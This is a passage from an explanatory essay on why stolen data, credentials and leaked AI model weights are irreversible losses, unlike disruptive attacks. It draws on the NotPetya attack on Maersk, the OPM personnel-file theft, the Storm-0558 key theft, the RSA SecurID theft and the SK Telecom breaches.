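# Stolen secrets and leaked model weights as cyber losses that cannot be undone

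## What copying takes away, and how it differs from disruption

Data theft is the copying of information by someone its owner has not authorised to have it. The word "theft" fits only in part. If a thief steals a painting, the owner no longer has it, and its return reverses the loss. Copying a file leaves the original in place, unaltered and usable, so the owner may not notice. The owner instead loses exclusivity, the state in which only authorised people hold the information.

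For much information, copying hardly matters. A bus timetable is just as useful to its publisher however many people have it. But a password, a negotiating position or a weapon design is valuable mostly because other people don't have it. Copying such a secret can destroy nearly all of its value to the owner, even though the original is intact.

Security engineers usually try to protect three properties of information. Confidentiality means that information stays secret from outsiders, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that it is usable when someone needs it. In *Data Confidentiality*, a practice guide from the US standards agency NIST, Fisher, Craft and colleagues (2024) cite the official definition of confidentiality, "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", and point out that all data exists so that some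 people or systems can reach it. An intruder who reads a customer file with a clerk's password is therefore committing a breach by doing what the clerk does as ordinary work, and a computer may record the two in exactly the same way.

Recovery means something different for availability, integrity and confidentiality. An organisation recovers availability by getting machines and data back into service, and a new server works as well as the one it replaces. It recovers integrity by restoring the data to a version from before the alteration. In their guide to recovering from data breaches, Fisher and colleagues write that no comparable process exists for confidentiality, because once an outsider has digital data, its owner has no "guaranteed method" of retrieving every copy. The owner can only limit the financial and reputational damage and try to prevent the next breach. A thief might delete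 the copy, but the owner would have no way to check.

Encrypting data before a theft limits the loss. A stolen encrypted file is of no practical use without its key, so the contents stay exclusive as long as the key stays secret. But people and programs have to decrypt data to work with it, and an intruder who reaches the decrypted data can read it too.

Backups are the standard remedy for lost availability and lost integrity, but each backup is also another copy that an attacker could steal.

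### NotPetya at Maersk: an attack that the victim repaired

In June 2017, one of the most destructive cyberattacks on record hit the Danish shipping group A.P. Moller-Maersk, which moves about one in five of the world's containers. It was a disruptive attack, meaning one that stops or damages systems or data, and the damage could be repaired.

The attackers had broken into the maker of MeDoc, a Ukrainian program for filing tax returns, and hidden a backdoor in its software updates. A server in Maersk's Ukrainian office downloaded an infected update on 22 June. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), an administrator logged on to that server on 26 June, which let the malware collect the administrator's credentials. The next day the malware, now called NotPetya, spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes and encrypted the infected machines within about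 an hour. It showed users a false disk-repair screen and then a ransom note, but its purpose was destruction. It could also spread using EternalBlue, an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. Maersk had patched against that tool, but the administrator's credentials were enough.

Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019) reports the damage that Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, listed at a conference that year. The malware destroyed 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of 6,200 servers and about 1,000 of 1,200 applications. The company also lost all printing and its shared files. Idaho National Laboratory reports that cranes or entry gates had trouble working at 17 port terminals. Banks later said that eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still ran.

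The hardest thing to replace was Active Directory, the Microsoft service that holds a company's user accounts and controls what people and machines may do. The servers that run it, called domain controllers, keep copies of one another's data, so losing one does no harm. NotPetya took out the ones it could reach. In Banks's account, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), one survived because a 48-hour power cut in Lagos had knocked it offline before the malware arrived. (Other published accounts put the server in Ghana.) A local administrator removed its hard drive, and Maersk's corporate jet collected them both. Banks estimated that the drive shortened the recovery by up to four weeks.

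The malware had not infected Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes or central storage, so backups survived, although the index to them was on an infected server. Microsoft found a way to break NotPetya's encryption, but only one device at a time. Banks chose to rebuild everything on Windows from scratch. About 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined his staff of 2,000, and sales and support workers learned to set up PCs. A plan to send the new software on USB sticks stalled at first because no shop had enough of them.

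Reported times for Maersk's recovery from NotPetya range from ten days to three months because they measure different stages of recovery. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* reports that Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. According to CIO Dive, Snabe added that a job of that size would normally take at least six months. Idaho National Laboratory counts 13 days until global applications were running again and several weeks until everything was. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* gives five weeks for rebuilding the whole technology estate, and Banks gave three months for the business to come fully back online.

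Customers felt the improvement much earlier. Maersk's *Quarterly Report* (2017) dates containment to 28 June, the first new bookings from existing customers to 29 June, and more normal operations to the week of 3 July. Maersk (2017) told investors that "all recoverable applications" were running by 16 August, which implies that some were not recoverable.

Estimates of the cost differ more than the dates do. Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* puts the effect on profit at $250 to 300 million, most of it at the container line in the third quarter. In 2019 Banks put the cost at $350 million, including $30 million for recovery, according to Idaho National Laboratory. In a 2025 talk he put the attack and recovery at $700 million, plus lost revenue. Because he gave that figure eight years after the attack and it is hard to reconcile with his earlier one, the company's published range deserves more weight,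 though it may exclude some spending on replacement equipment.

On every version except the last, most of the cost was business that Maersk could not do while its systems were down. FreightWaves' *Maersk* reported that the group lost about 70,000 TEU of cargo (a TEU is one twenty-foot container) in the two weeks after the attack. That is roughly 8 per cent of what Maersk would carry in two weeks at the preceding quarter's volumes. The chief executive did not expect to lose any customers in the long term.

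Maersk also reported that no data had gone to third parties. If that is right, the company lost availability on an enormous scale but kept its exclusivity, because the information it held privately on 26 June was still private in August.

### The same machines, copied

Suppose the intruders had used the same backdoor and the same administrator's credentials to copy the data on Maersk's machines and left the machines running. This is plausible, because Idaho National Laboratory notes that the MeDoc backdoor could gather data as well as run programs.

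Had the attackers copied Maersk's data instead of disrupting its systems, nobody would have noticed anything on the morning of 27 June. Maersk's operations centre raised the alarm because some sales agents were not logging on as expected and others were dropping off, and copying produces no such sign. Even if Maersk had discovered the theft, perhaps months later, almost none of that summer's recovery work would have helped. The servers would still have worked, so none would have needed reinstalling, and restoring from backup would have returned data that Maersk already had. The drive from Lagos was valuable in June 2017 because it was a complete spare copy of the company's accounts and permissions. After a theft, the problem is that someone else has a spare copy.

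Some of the work would still have been worth doing. Banks's decision to shut down the network, which took six to eight hours to carry out, would have stopped any copying still under way. The company could also have warned customers and staff, and replaced every password and key the intruders took so that the stolen ones no longer worked. But no number of consultants could have erased the intruders' copies of the contracts, bookings and staff files.

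The company could have paid the thieves to delete what they took, but it would have had only their promise that they had done so. A repair equivalent to Maersk's would require every other holder of the information to delete it, and a victim doesn't know who they all are and can't access their machines.

### Damage that grows and damage that is fixed

The practical difference lies in what a fast response buys. For a disruptive attack, a rough formula for the loss is

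loss = R + c × T

where R is the cost of repair, c the business lost per day of outage, and T the number of days. Banks's 2019 figures give R as $30 million and the lost business as about $320 million. If all of that fell within the two weeks for which the company counted lost cargo, c averages some $23 million a day. The real losses surely bunched in the first days and then tailed off, so the average is only a guide. But even at a quarter of that rate, the four weeks that the Lagos drive may have saved would have cost another $160 million.

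NotPetya is a good test of the formula because the destruction was so quick. The malware ran out of machines to infect in seven minutes, too fast for any human response to stop it. Most of the cost still built up afterwards, day by day, and Maersk controlled how long that went on. Disruptive attacks do some permanent harm, such as destroying data that has no backup or harming patients through a hospital outage. But for most victims, resuming work repairs most of the damage.

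For theft, the loss is a sum over items:

loss = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

where each v is the harm that follows from an outsider's holding one particular item, and n is the number of items that left before the owner cut off access. Time enters only through n. Take an intruder who copies 1,000 customer files an hour from a store of 10,000. An owner who cuts the connection after three hours has saved 7,000 files. An owner who takes four hours has saved 6,000. In neither case does anything done in the fifth hour, or the fifth week, bring back exclusivity over a file that went in the first. Fisher and colleagues are careful on this point: the purpose of containing a breach, in their list, is that no more data leaks out.

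The harm from a theft is "fixed" only in a limited sense. Its consequences can take years to arrive as the thief uses the copy, and a secret usually loses value with age whether or not anyone steals it. The owner can also make some stolen items, especially passwords, worthless to the thief. But the owner cannot shrink the loss simply by working faster, as Maersk did, because there is no outage to end.

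Disruption and copying therefore call for different defensive spending. Against disruption, money spent on recovery (offline backups, rehearsed rebuilds, spare staff) can replace some of the money spent on keeping intruders out. Banks drew roughly that lesson in 2019, when he told his audience that prevention alone was unlikely to work and that companies should invest in automatic detection and response. The same advice helps against theft only while there is something left to take. It helps a great deal when the valuable material is spread over millions of records and slow to copy. When nearly all the value is in a single item, a response that begins after the item has been copied cannot protect that value.

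### One holder or everyone

A copy can stay with whoever took it or become public, and the harm differs. If only one outsider has the material, the owner keeps its exclusivity against everyone else. A rival that secretly reads Maersk's contracts can use them to underbid it, an advantage Maersk's other rivals don't have. A sole holder often has reasons to keep quiet, since publishing the material would give its own competitors the same advantage and alert the victim.

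Publication removes exclusivity altogether and lets more people do harm. Once a secret is online, a petty fraudster can exploit it, when previously perhaps only a foreign intelligence service could. But publication also alerts the owner, and everyone the material concerns, to the loss.

A secret held by a single thief can become public at any moment, because the thief may publish it, deliberately or carelessly, and the thief's computer is as open to burglary as the victim's was. Publication cannot be reversed, and criminals make money from that. Fisher and colleagues' guide covers ransomware whose operators also threaten to leak the data. The victim can restore the encrypted machines from backup without paying, as Maersk did, but the demand still has force because the victim would much rather have one outside holder than millions.

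### Model weights, and three questions to ask of any theft

The weights of an artificial-intelligence model come close to the case where a single item carries nearly all the value. A model that answers questions or writes software consists largely of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Training the strongest models takes enormous computing power and many specialists, but the resulting files are easy to copy. A thief who has the weights, the code to run them and enough suitable hardware has a working model without repeating the training. The developer still has its model and can go on selling access to it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models have no exclusivity to lose. Other developers have to keep their weights secret while storing them on the machines that answer users every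 day.

The size of the loss from any stolen secret depends on who holds the copy, what they can do with it, and how long it matters.

On the morning of the NotPetya attack, Banks sent analysts to a nearby café to find out whether Maersk was the intended target. He thought the attackers might be environmental activists, because Maersk burns a great deal of fuel, or somebody who wanted to disrupt the plans of the US military, its largest customer. He also considered the Chinese government, which he called Maersk's biggest competitor. NotPetya was in fact aimed at Ukraine. Since a wiped laptop is equally useless whoever wiped it, knowing who was responsible made little difference to the repair.

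If someone had copied the data on the machines, the harm would have depended on who took it. Activists would probably have published whatever embarrassed the company. A military adversary would have looked for records of the army's cargo and kept quiet about finding them. A competitor would have looked for the price lists, which it could have used to undercut the company only if it had ships to offer.

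How long a stolen copy matters varies just as much, even within one company's files. A list of containers due in port in the first week of July 2017 was of little use to anyone by August. A freight contract stays sensitive until the parties renegotiate it. An employee's date of birth and family history never change, so the personnel records that intruders copied from the US government in 2014 and 2015 can still harm the people they describe. Model weights fall somewhere between these extremes, depending on how soon other developers build or publish something as good.

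## The theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the federal government's central personnel agency. In 2014 it also ran most of the government's background investigations, which help decide who may see classified material, and it kept the results for years. Between July 2014 and March 2015 an intruder copied three large collections of OPM's files, covering about 22 million people, but OPM could still use all of the files.

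The fullest public account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report that the committee's Republican staff wrote after a year-long investigation. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, refused to support it. According to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), he thought the staff had played down private contractors' responsibility and treated OPM's technology chief unfairly.

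### The intruder OPM watched and the one it missed

The staff dated the first known intrusion to July 2012, based on malware that investigators found three years later. Because OPM had logged so little traffic, the staff concluded that "the country will never know with complete certainty" which documents the attackers copied in the 17 months or so after that intrusion.

On 20 March 2014 US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, told OPM that a third party had spotted data leaving OPM's network. The intruder, known as Hacker X1, was taking manuals and other documents about the systems that held the background files. A witness from the response team says in the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) that such documents could contain the names of accounts and machines and would show an attacker how the systems fitted together. OPM could not get the manuals back,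 but it could have made them less useful by changing the systems they described. As far as the surviving logs show, the intruder had not yet taken the personal files.

OPM and US-CERT watched X1 for two months before expelling the intruder, to learn what it was after. Waiting can make sense, because an owner who closes one entry point before finding the others warns the intruder, who may come back by a route nobody is watching. But an intruder under observation can keep stealing, and X1 took documents during those weeks. According to Krebs on Security (2016), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, OPM stopped watching after X1 put keystroke-recording software on the workstations of several database administrators, which brought the background files within reach. On 27 May OPM carried out a mass clean-up that it called the Big Bang, and X1 lost access.

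By then OPM had a second intruder, Hacker X2, who had logged in on 7 May with the credentials of KeyPoint, a contractor that performed background checks. Hacker X2 then installed malware and created a backdoor. OPM did not detect the login despite its closer monitoring, and the Big Bang did not remove the backdoor.

X2 spent the next eight weeks exploring. The trade magazine FCW obtained an official timeline that puts the start of copying on 3 July (*The OPM breach details you haven't seen*, 2015). Finding the backdoor in the five weeks between the Big Bang and that date would have saved all three collections. The table combines the dates from FCW and the committee.

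| What X2 copied | When | Days since X2's first login | Which collections were still safe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background-investigation files | 3 July to August 2014 | 57 (start) | Personnel records and fingerprints |
| Personnel records | 15 December 2014 | 222 | Fingerprints |
| Fingerprints | About 26 March 2015 | 323 | None |
| (OPM discovers X2) | 15 April 2015 | 343 | None |

The committee's staff believed that OPM could have delayed or reduced the theft by requiring a second proof of identity, such as an official ID card, as soon as it learned that attackers wanted the background files. In 2014, 99 per cent of users needed only a password to reach OPM's networks. The staff's argument is persuasive for 7 May, when X2 got in with a contractor's credentials, but less so for later dates. OPM adopted two-factor login for remote users in early 2015, but by then X2 had a backdoor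 and had taken the background and personnel files.

Moving old files off the network would have helped even with X2 inside. At the second House Oversight Committee (2015) hearing on the breach, that June, a member asked why the forms of people no longer under investigation were on the network, and suggested walling them off. The trade association AFCEA reported OPM's warning that anyone who had a background check since 2000 might have had data stolen, with a smaller risk for earlier applicants. One summer's copying therefore reached back about 14 years. Walling off old files lowers the total loss from a theft by cutting the number of items an intruder can reach, whether or not anybody notices the intruder.

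In July 2014, press reports about X1 forced OPM to acknowledge that material had left its network, but it said that no personal information had been taken. That month, X2 was copying the background files. In October, X2 moved from OPM's network to an Interior Department data centre that held the personnel records, and it copied them on 15 December.

OPM discovered the second intruder on 15 April 2015, after a contractor on its security team reported suspicious encrypted traffic. A decryption tool the agency had introduced the previous December helped expose it. The traffic was linked to opmsecurity.org, a domain registered under the name Steve Rogers, the comic-book hero Captain America.

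The response was then quick. Investigators realised within two days that the personnel records were also at risk, and on 23 April they found traces of the December copying in old traffic records. OPM had evicted the intruder by 24 April, according to the official timeline. A former homeland-security official told FCW that this seemed rather quick, because it is easier to be sure that malware has gone than that the people behind it have. Nine days of fast work restored a large part of Maersk's business, but OPM's nine-day response could protect only what X2 had not yet taken, and all three collections had already been stolen.

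Acting faster could still have helped by warning people before the thief used the files. Someone who knows that a foreign intelligence service may have read their file can be wary of a friendly stranger who seems to share all their interests. OPM announced the loss of the personnel records on 4 June 2015 and of the background files on 9 July. The Defense Department finished sending the first round of letters about the background files that December, about 16 months after they were stolen.

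Krebs also raised a worry he had heard from a source in the intelligence community. Intruders who could read the clearance system undetected for so long might also have altered it, for instance by granting clearances to their own recruits. He had found no good answer. Such tampering would be a loss of integrity, which OPM could in principle repair from older copies.

### What was in the files

The personnel records held the names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers of about 4.2 million current and former federal employees. The background files covered 21.5 million people, whom a letter from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025) divides into 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly applicants' spouses or partners. About 3.6 million people were in both collections, so the total was 22.1 million.

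Investigators also found that X2 had taken 5.6 million people's fingerprints, which nobody can replace. The first public figure was 1.1 million. OPM raised it in September 2015, so it was still learning what had been stolen five months after discovering the theft. According to AFCEA, X2 also took the usernames and passwords that applicants had used to fill in their forms online. These were among the few stolen items that OPM could cancel.

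Many of the background files began with Standard Form 86 (SF-86), the questionnaire of more than a hundred pages that people complete when applying for a national-security clearance. Applicants list where they have lived and worked over the previous decade, and give the birthplace and citizenship of parents, siblings, children and in-laws. They describe foreign travel, foreign property and close contacts with foreigners. They must also disclose bankruptcies, unpaid debts, gambling losses, arrests, drug use and some mental-health treatment.

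The government asks for all this to find anything that another state could use to put pressure on the applicant. A foreign intelligence service could use the completed forms to apply that pressure, with most of the research already done. It could pick out officials who have heavy debts, or a brother who lives within reach of its own police. Joel Brenner, once a senior lawyer at the National Security Agency, calls the files "a gold mine for a foreign intelligence service" in *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a training document from ODNI, the office that coordinates the US spy agencies.

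A single SF-86 can also name dozens of relatives, neighbours, former colleagues and friends abroad who never agreed to be listed. Most of these people are not included in the count of 21.5 million, and a foreign friend of an American official may be at greater risk than the official.

### Ten years of credit monitoring

The government mainly helped the victims by paying for protection against identity theft. OPM first spent $20 million on these services for the 4.2 million people whose personnel records were stolen. In September 2015, OPM (2015) announced a $133 million award to ID Experts to cover the 21.5 million for three years. Victims got insurance, help restoring a stolen identity, and credit monitoring, which alerts people to unexpected activity on their credit records. Congress later required OPM to extend the coverage to at least ten years and raise the insurance from $1 million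 to $5 million per person.

Government Executive's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* reports two identity protection contracts with ID Experts, one worth $340 million and the other up to $416 million. If the second reached its ceiling, the two cost $756 million, or about $34 for each victim over the decade. That combined maximum is more than 100 times the $7 million OPM spent on cybersecurity in the 2015 fiscal year, the smallest sum for any agency in the staff report's table. No budget can guarantee that intruders stay out, but two-factor login was already a federal requirement, and the staff concluded that the breach was preventable.

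The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, thought the government was paying too much. It called the level of coverage "likely unnecessary" and warned that such a high level might distort the market for identity-theft insurance.

Victims who sued reached a settlement in 2022 that set aside $63 million for people who could show financial hardship as a result of the breach. Just over 5,000 people did, and they received a total of $4.8 million, or about $950 each. The other $58.2 million went back to the Treasury.

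OPM considered extending the protection beyond ten years but decided against it. A spokesperson told Government Executive that an extension would not be a responsible use of public money, given the high cost and "the very low level of claims in recent years". Individual cover began to expire in late 2025, ten years after each person enrolled, and the programme ended on 30 September 2026.

The *RECOVER PII Act* (2026), named for personally identifiable information, would extend the victims' identity protection for the rest of their lives, with the same $5 million of insurance. Senator Warner and Eleanor Holmes Norton, the District of Columbia's delegate to the House, introduced it in their respective chambers on 3 August 2026. The Senate version went to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and the House version to three committees. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers spring to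 save ID theft services for OPM breach victims* reported that the bill had no Republican sponsors, although Republicans controlled both chambers, and that similar bills had failed before. There is no sign that either version had left committee by early December 2026, two months after the existing protection ended.

Identity protection makes sense if the files reach criminals, who could commit fraud with the Social Security numbers alone. According to Warner's 2025 letter, issuing millions of new numbers "was not practicable". The letter cites reports that the government did give new numbers to some of the several hundred people whose details it exposed by mistake in March 2025, when it published files on the Kennedy assassination.

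But there is little sign that criminals ever got the files. *Warner, Norton, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Give Lifetime Protections to Federal Workers* (2026), a press release from Sen. Mark Warner's office, acknowledges that much of the data has never publicly resurfaced. An intelligence service would have good reason to keep the files to itself. The small number of claims is consistent with a thief who had no interest in bank accounts, but it is weak evidence, because victims may not have enrolled or may not have been able to tell which of many breaches had exposed them. Still, OPM's case for stopping credit monitoring is stronger than it first looks, because monitoring does not defend against a foreign spy service, even though the bill's sponsors are right that the exposure lasts for life.

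A less prominent part of the bill addresses the danger more directly by letting agencies reimburse staff for services that remove their personal details from the internet. DiMolfetta (2026) explains in *Lawmakers propose giving 2015 OPM breach victims identity protection for life* that a foreign intelligence service can keep the OPM records for years and combine them with data from other sources, and that a junior employee's file gains value if that person later moves to a sensitive post. Victims can at least reduce the amount of newer information available to match with their OPM files.

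### Evidence of harm to intelligence work

Matching the stolen files against other records can expose people who are not in the files. American spies abroad often pose as diplomats. OPM handled background checks for the State Department, but the CIA did its own. Someone who had the OPM files and a list of the staff at an American embassy could look for supposed diplomats with no OPM record. OPM would not send a breach notice to people exposed this way, because it had lost no records about them.

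The theft also complicates adding up losses as if each stolen item did separate harm. A single clearance file contains information about one official and that official's family. When the set is nearly complete, a person's absence from it can also reveal something, so the last few million records may have added more harm than the first few million.

In September 2015 the Washington Post reported that the CIA had withdrawn a number of officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution. According to Krebs's summary, the main reason was that the stolen data would have let the Chinese government work out who they were. The report is good evidence that the breach disrupted American intelligence work, since moving officers is expensive and breaks off their contacts, but it does not show that China had identified any of them.

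In August 2015 the Los Angeles Times reported that Chinese and Russian services were cross-referencing hacked databases, including clearance applications, airline records and medical insurance forms, to identify American intelligence officers. Two unnamed US officials told the paper that this had exposed at least one clandestine network of engineers and scientists who gave technical help to undercover operatives. In December 2020 Foreign Policy, citing former officials, reported that from around 2013 Chinese intelligence had been quickly identifying undercover CIA personnel who flew into African and European countries.

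Neither account separates the effect of the OPM files from that of other stolen data. The Los Angeles Times described several stolen databases, and an analyst with airline records may not need a clearance form to spot a false identity. The dates in Foreign Policy are a bigger problem, because it describes identifications in 2013 and X2 did not start copying the background files until July 2014. OPM material could have contributed to the 2013 identifications only if intruders had taken some of it earlier, in the period for which OPM has no logs, which is possible but unproven. The breach probably helped China identify American officers, and it certainly forced the CIA to act as if it had, but no public evidence ties a particular exposure to the breach alone.

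The public may never get better evidence. An intelligence service that benefits from stolen files has every reason to hide that benefit, and the victim's agencies don't publish lists of officers whose cover was blown. According to the staff report, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*, the damage to the intelligence community "will never be truly known".

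### Why governments put up with espionage

The staff linked the intrusions to two hacking groups, Axiom and Deep Panda, which security companies associate with China, though the committee's chairman declined to name a country. In December 2015 China's state news agency said that criminals, not the state, were behind the theft. Most American officials and outside analysts have treated it as Chinese espionage.

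James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect in June 2015. He said that one had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for what they had done, and that the United States would not have hesitated given the same chance. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the NSA, said that in office he would have taken the equivalent Chinese files without a second thought. He considered such records a legitimate target and thought the shame belonged to the United States for failing to protect its own. In ODNI's case study, he says that "there's no fixing it" and that the data will remain a treasure trove until the people in it "age off".

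In September 2015 Clapper warned the Senate Armed Services Committee that people in glass houses should not throw stones. John McCain, the committee's chairman, called it astounding that America's own spying should excuse the theft of its most important secrets.

Most governments share Clapper's position. Almost every state makes spying against itself a crime, but international law has no general ban on peacetime espionage, and a government that demanded one would have to give up its own spying. The agreement on hacking that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached in September 2015 covered the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, but not the copying of a rival government's personnel files.

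Governments react more harshly to disruption than to theft. In February 2018, for example, the American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and the United States cited the attack the next month when it imposed sanctions. The Obama administration never formally accused China of the OPM theft. One reason for the difference is that NotPetya visibly stopped ports and factories in many countries within hours, while the copying at OPM interrupted nothing. A victim government may also prefer to say little, because a detailed accusation shows the thief how investigators caught it.

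Stealing data and disabling systems also carry different risks of escalation. An attack that shuts down a rival's systems could be the first move in a war, and a government that lets one pass may invite another. Reading a rival's files leaves its armed forces and economy working as before. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a backdoor for copying files can often be used to wipe them, and the victim cannot see which the intruder intends.

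Retaliation can also achieve less after a theft. Pressure on an attacker may end an outage or extract a working decryption key, but nothing the United States could have done to China would have made the clearance files secret again. It could only have hoped to discourage the next theft.

In February 2020 the US Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with stealing the records of about 145 million Americans from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. William Barr, then the attorney general, said that the United States did not normally bring such charges against another country's soldiers or spies, but made an exception for the indiscriminate theft of civilians' personal data. The OPM theft does not fit neatly on either side of that distinction, because clearance holders are a traditional target for spies but the stolen files also covered 1.8 million people who had never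 applied for a clearance.

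## Replacing stolen passwords, keys and attack tools

After its breach, OPM could cancel the stolen passwords but could do nothing about the stolen birth dates, which are useful to a thief because they are true. A password is useful only as long as some computer accepts it, and whoever runs that computer can set it to reject the password.

Security engineers use the term revocation for declaring a stolen credential invalid and issuing a new one. A credential is anything a person or program presents to prove identity or permission, such as a password, a cryptographic key or the chip in a staff pass. Of all the remedies for theft, revocation is most like Maersk's rebuilding of its servers, because the stolen copy stops working.

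The owner first has to learn which credential has been stolen. Before issuing a replacement, the owner has to remove the intruder from the machines where people will use it, because an intruder who can record keystrokes will collect the new password too. The owner can then issue the replacement and make every system refuse the old credential. Many systems also give logged-in users a temporary pass so that they don't have to type the password on every page. These passes can keep working after the password is changed, so the owner has to cancel them too. Finally, the owner has to find out what the thief did while the credential worked, which is slow, and revoking the credential doesn't reverse any of those actions.

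### A signing key two years past its retirement date

In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 used a key it had stolen from Microsoft to read email in the company's cloud. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a US government panel that included people from industry, treats the group as affiliated with the Chinese state.

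When someone logs in to web email, Microsoft's identity system checks the password and gives the browser a token, a short piece of data that names the user and carries a digital signature. The mail servers check the signature instead of the password, so anyone who holds the signing key can write a valid token for any user, whatever the user's password. The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. A flaw in Microsoft's checking software made the mail servers accept it for company and government accounts too, so it gave access to essentially every mailbox on the service.

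Storm-0558 was selective, entering the accounts of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. Its first known access was on 15 May. The State Department noticed unusual activity on 15 June through an alert it had built on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. It told Microsoft the next day.

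Microsoft assumed at first that the intruders had stolen ordinary logins or broken into users' devices. On that advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting phones and other devices from British victims, which did not help. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, 40 days after the first known access. The panel's dates are slightly inconsistent, because it also has Microsoft discovering the forged tokens on 26 June and clearing the last credentials made with the key by the 27th. Whichever dates are right, invalidating the key was quick, and most of the 40 days passed before Microsoft found out that a key had been stolen.

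Invalidating the key had an immediate effect. Storm-0558 tried to make new tokens with it, failed, and turned to phishing (tricking people into handing over their logins) to get back into the same mailboxes. Microsoft also used signatures made with the key to trace how far the intruders had gone, since no legitimate system was still signing with it.

But by then Storm-0558 had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Some of the accounts belonged to people preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing that month. Once the key no longer worked, the British investigators turned from stopping the intruders to working out what they had taken.

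Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced its consumer keys manually and infrequently, and stopped altogether that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no system to alert staff when a key was getting old. Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, and Microsoft suspects, without direct evidence, that this intrusion led to the theft of the key. If so, retiring the key on schedule would have made it useless before the group stole it.

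A fixed expiry date cancels a key on schedule whether or not anyone has noticed a theft, which helps a lot against a careful thief. Nine months after the discovery of Storm-0558's intrusion, Microsoft was still investigating its 46 hypotheses and could not show how the group got the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board adds that the group may have taken other keys, and an owner can't single out a key for cancellation if it doesn't know the key was stolen.

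### When the secret is inside an object

Security researchers also link Storm-0558 to a 2011 theft from RSA, an American security company. RSA made SecurID tokens, small devices that show a new numerical code every minute or so, which employees type in when they log in from outside the office. Each token calculates its codes from the time and its seed, a secret number stored in the token. A server at the employer holds the same seed and repeats the calculation to check the code. An intercepted code soon expires, but a thief who has the seed can calculate every code the token will show.

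In March 2011, intruders stole such seeds from RSA. RSA told Congress that October that it had discovered the attack in progress and so could warn customers quickly. WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* describes how RSA analyst Todd Leetham almost caught up with the intruders three or four days after he started tracking them.

RSA's warning gave little detail. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, complained at the time that nobody outside the company could judge the damage without knowing what had been stolen. In *RSA Security, Inc Hacked*, he also pointed out that the tokens had no upgrade path, so cancelling a seed meant physically replacing the device. A seed alone does not open an account, because the thief also needs the user's PIN and has to know whose token the seed belongs to. For nearly three months, most customers kept the tokens they had.

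Intruders used data stolen from RSA, which makes SecurID login tokens, to attack the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. RSA offered replacements in early June, and Lockheed alone was swapping 45,000 tokens, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens* (2011) reported that RSA would replace nearly all of the 40 million tokens in use. The security company Sophos doubted this, because RSA's notice suggested that some clients would get extra checks on risky logins instead. RSA's parent company spent $66 million on new tokens and on monitoring transactions, Infosecurity Magazine reported. That is $1.65 for each of the 40 million tokens, which seems too little to make and ship them, so Sophos was probably right.

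A phone's SIM card holds an identification number and a secret key, and the mobile operator keeps copies of both on a central server. When the phone connects, the network sends it a random number. The card and the server each combine that number with the key, and the phone gets service if the results match.

In April 2025 SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, found that intruders had reached that server. According to the government's final findings, reported in Daum's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach*, the intruders took 9.82 gigabytes of data, or about 26.96 million records. The records covered practically every subscriber, although CyberInsider notes that some were test entries. Investigators found malware on 28 of the company's 42,605 servers. In May they dated the earliest of it to June 2022, according to *Nearly 27 million mobile fingerprints leaked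 in South Korean telecom data breach* (Kan, 2025), but the final findings moved that date back to August 2021, more than three and a half years before the company discovered the breach. U.S. Forces Korea warned its people that a thief could use the data to clone a SIM, receive the victim's security codes and get into banking apps.

On 28 April SK Telecom began offering new cards to its 23 million users. Long queues formed, and The Korea Times (2025) reported that supply fell far short of demand. Even at 100,000 cards a day, replacing every user's card would have taken 230 days.

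The company also had a quicker, cruder defence, which tied each subscriber's SIM to one handset so that a cloned card would fail in another phone. The government said this would prevent cloning because the intruders had not taken the codes that identify handsets. The company and outside experts still recommended a new card as the surest protection. Meanwhile, fraudsters sent phishing messages offering a "free SIM replacement". Two other compromised servers had held names and dates of birth, which a new card does not change.

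Microsoft could disable its key within days of finding the problem because the key worked only through systems that Microsoft ran or supplied. RSA and SK Telecom had to deliver a physical replacement to each user, and until it arrived they had to choose between leaving the stolen secret valid and locking the user out.

### Keys that change with every message

Revoking a stolen encryption key does not protect messages the thief has already recorded, because the thief can use the key to decrypt them without a server's approval. Cryptographers limit the damage in advance by changing keys so often that each one unlocks very little.

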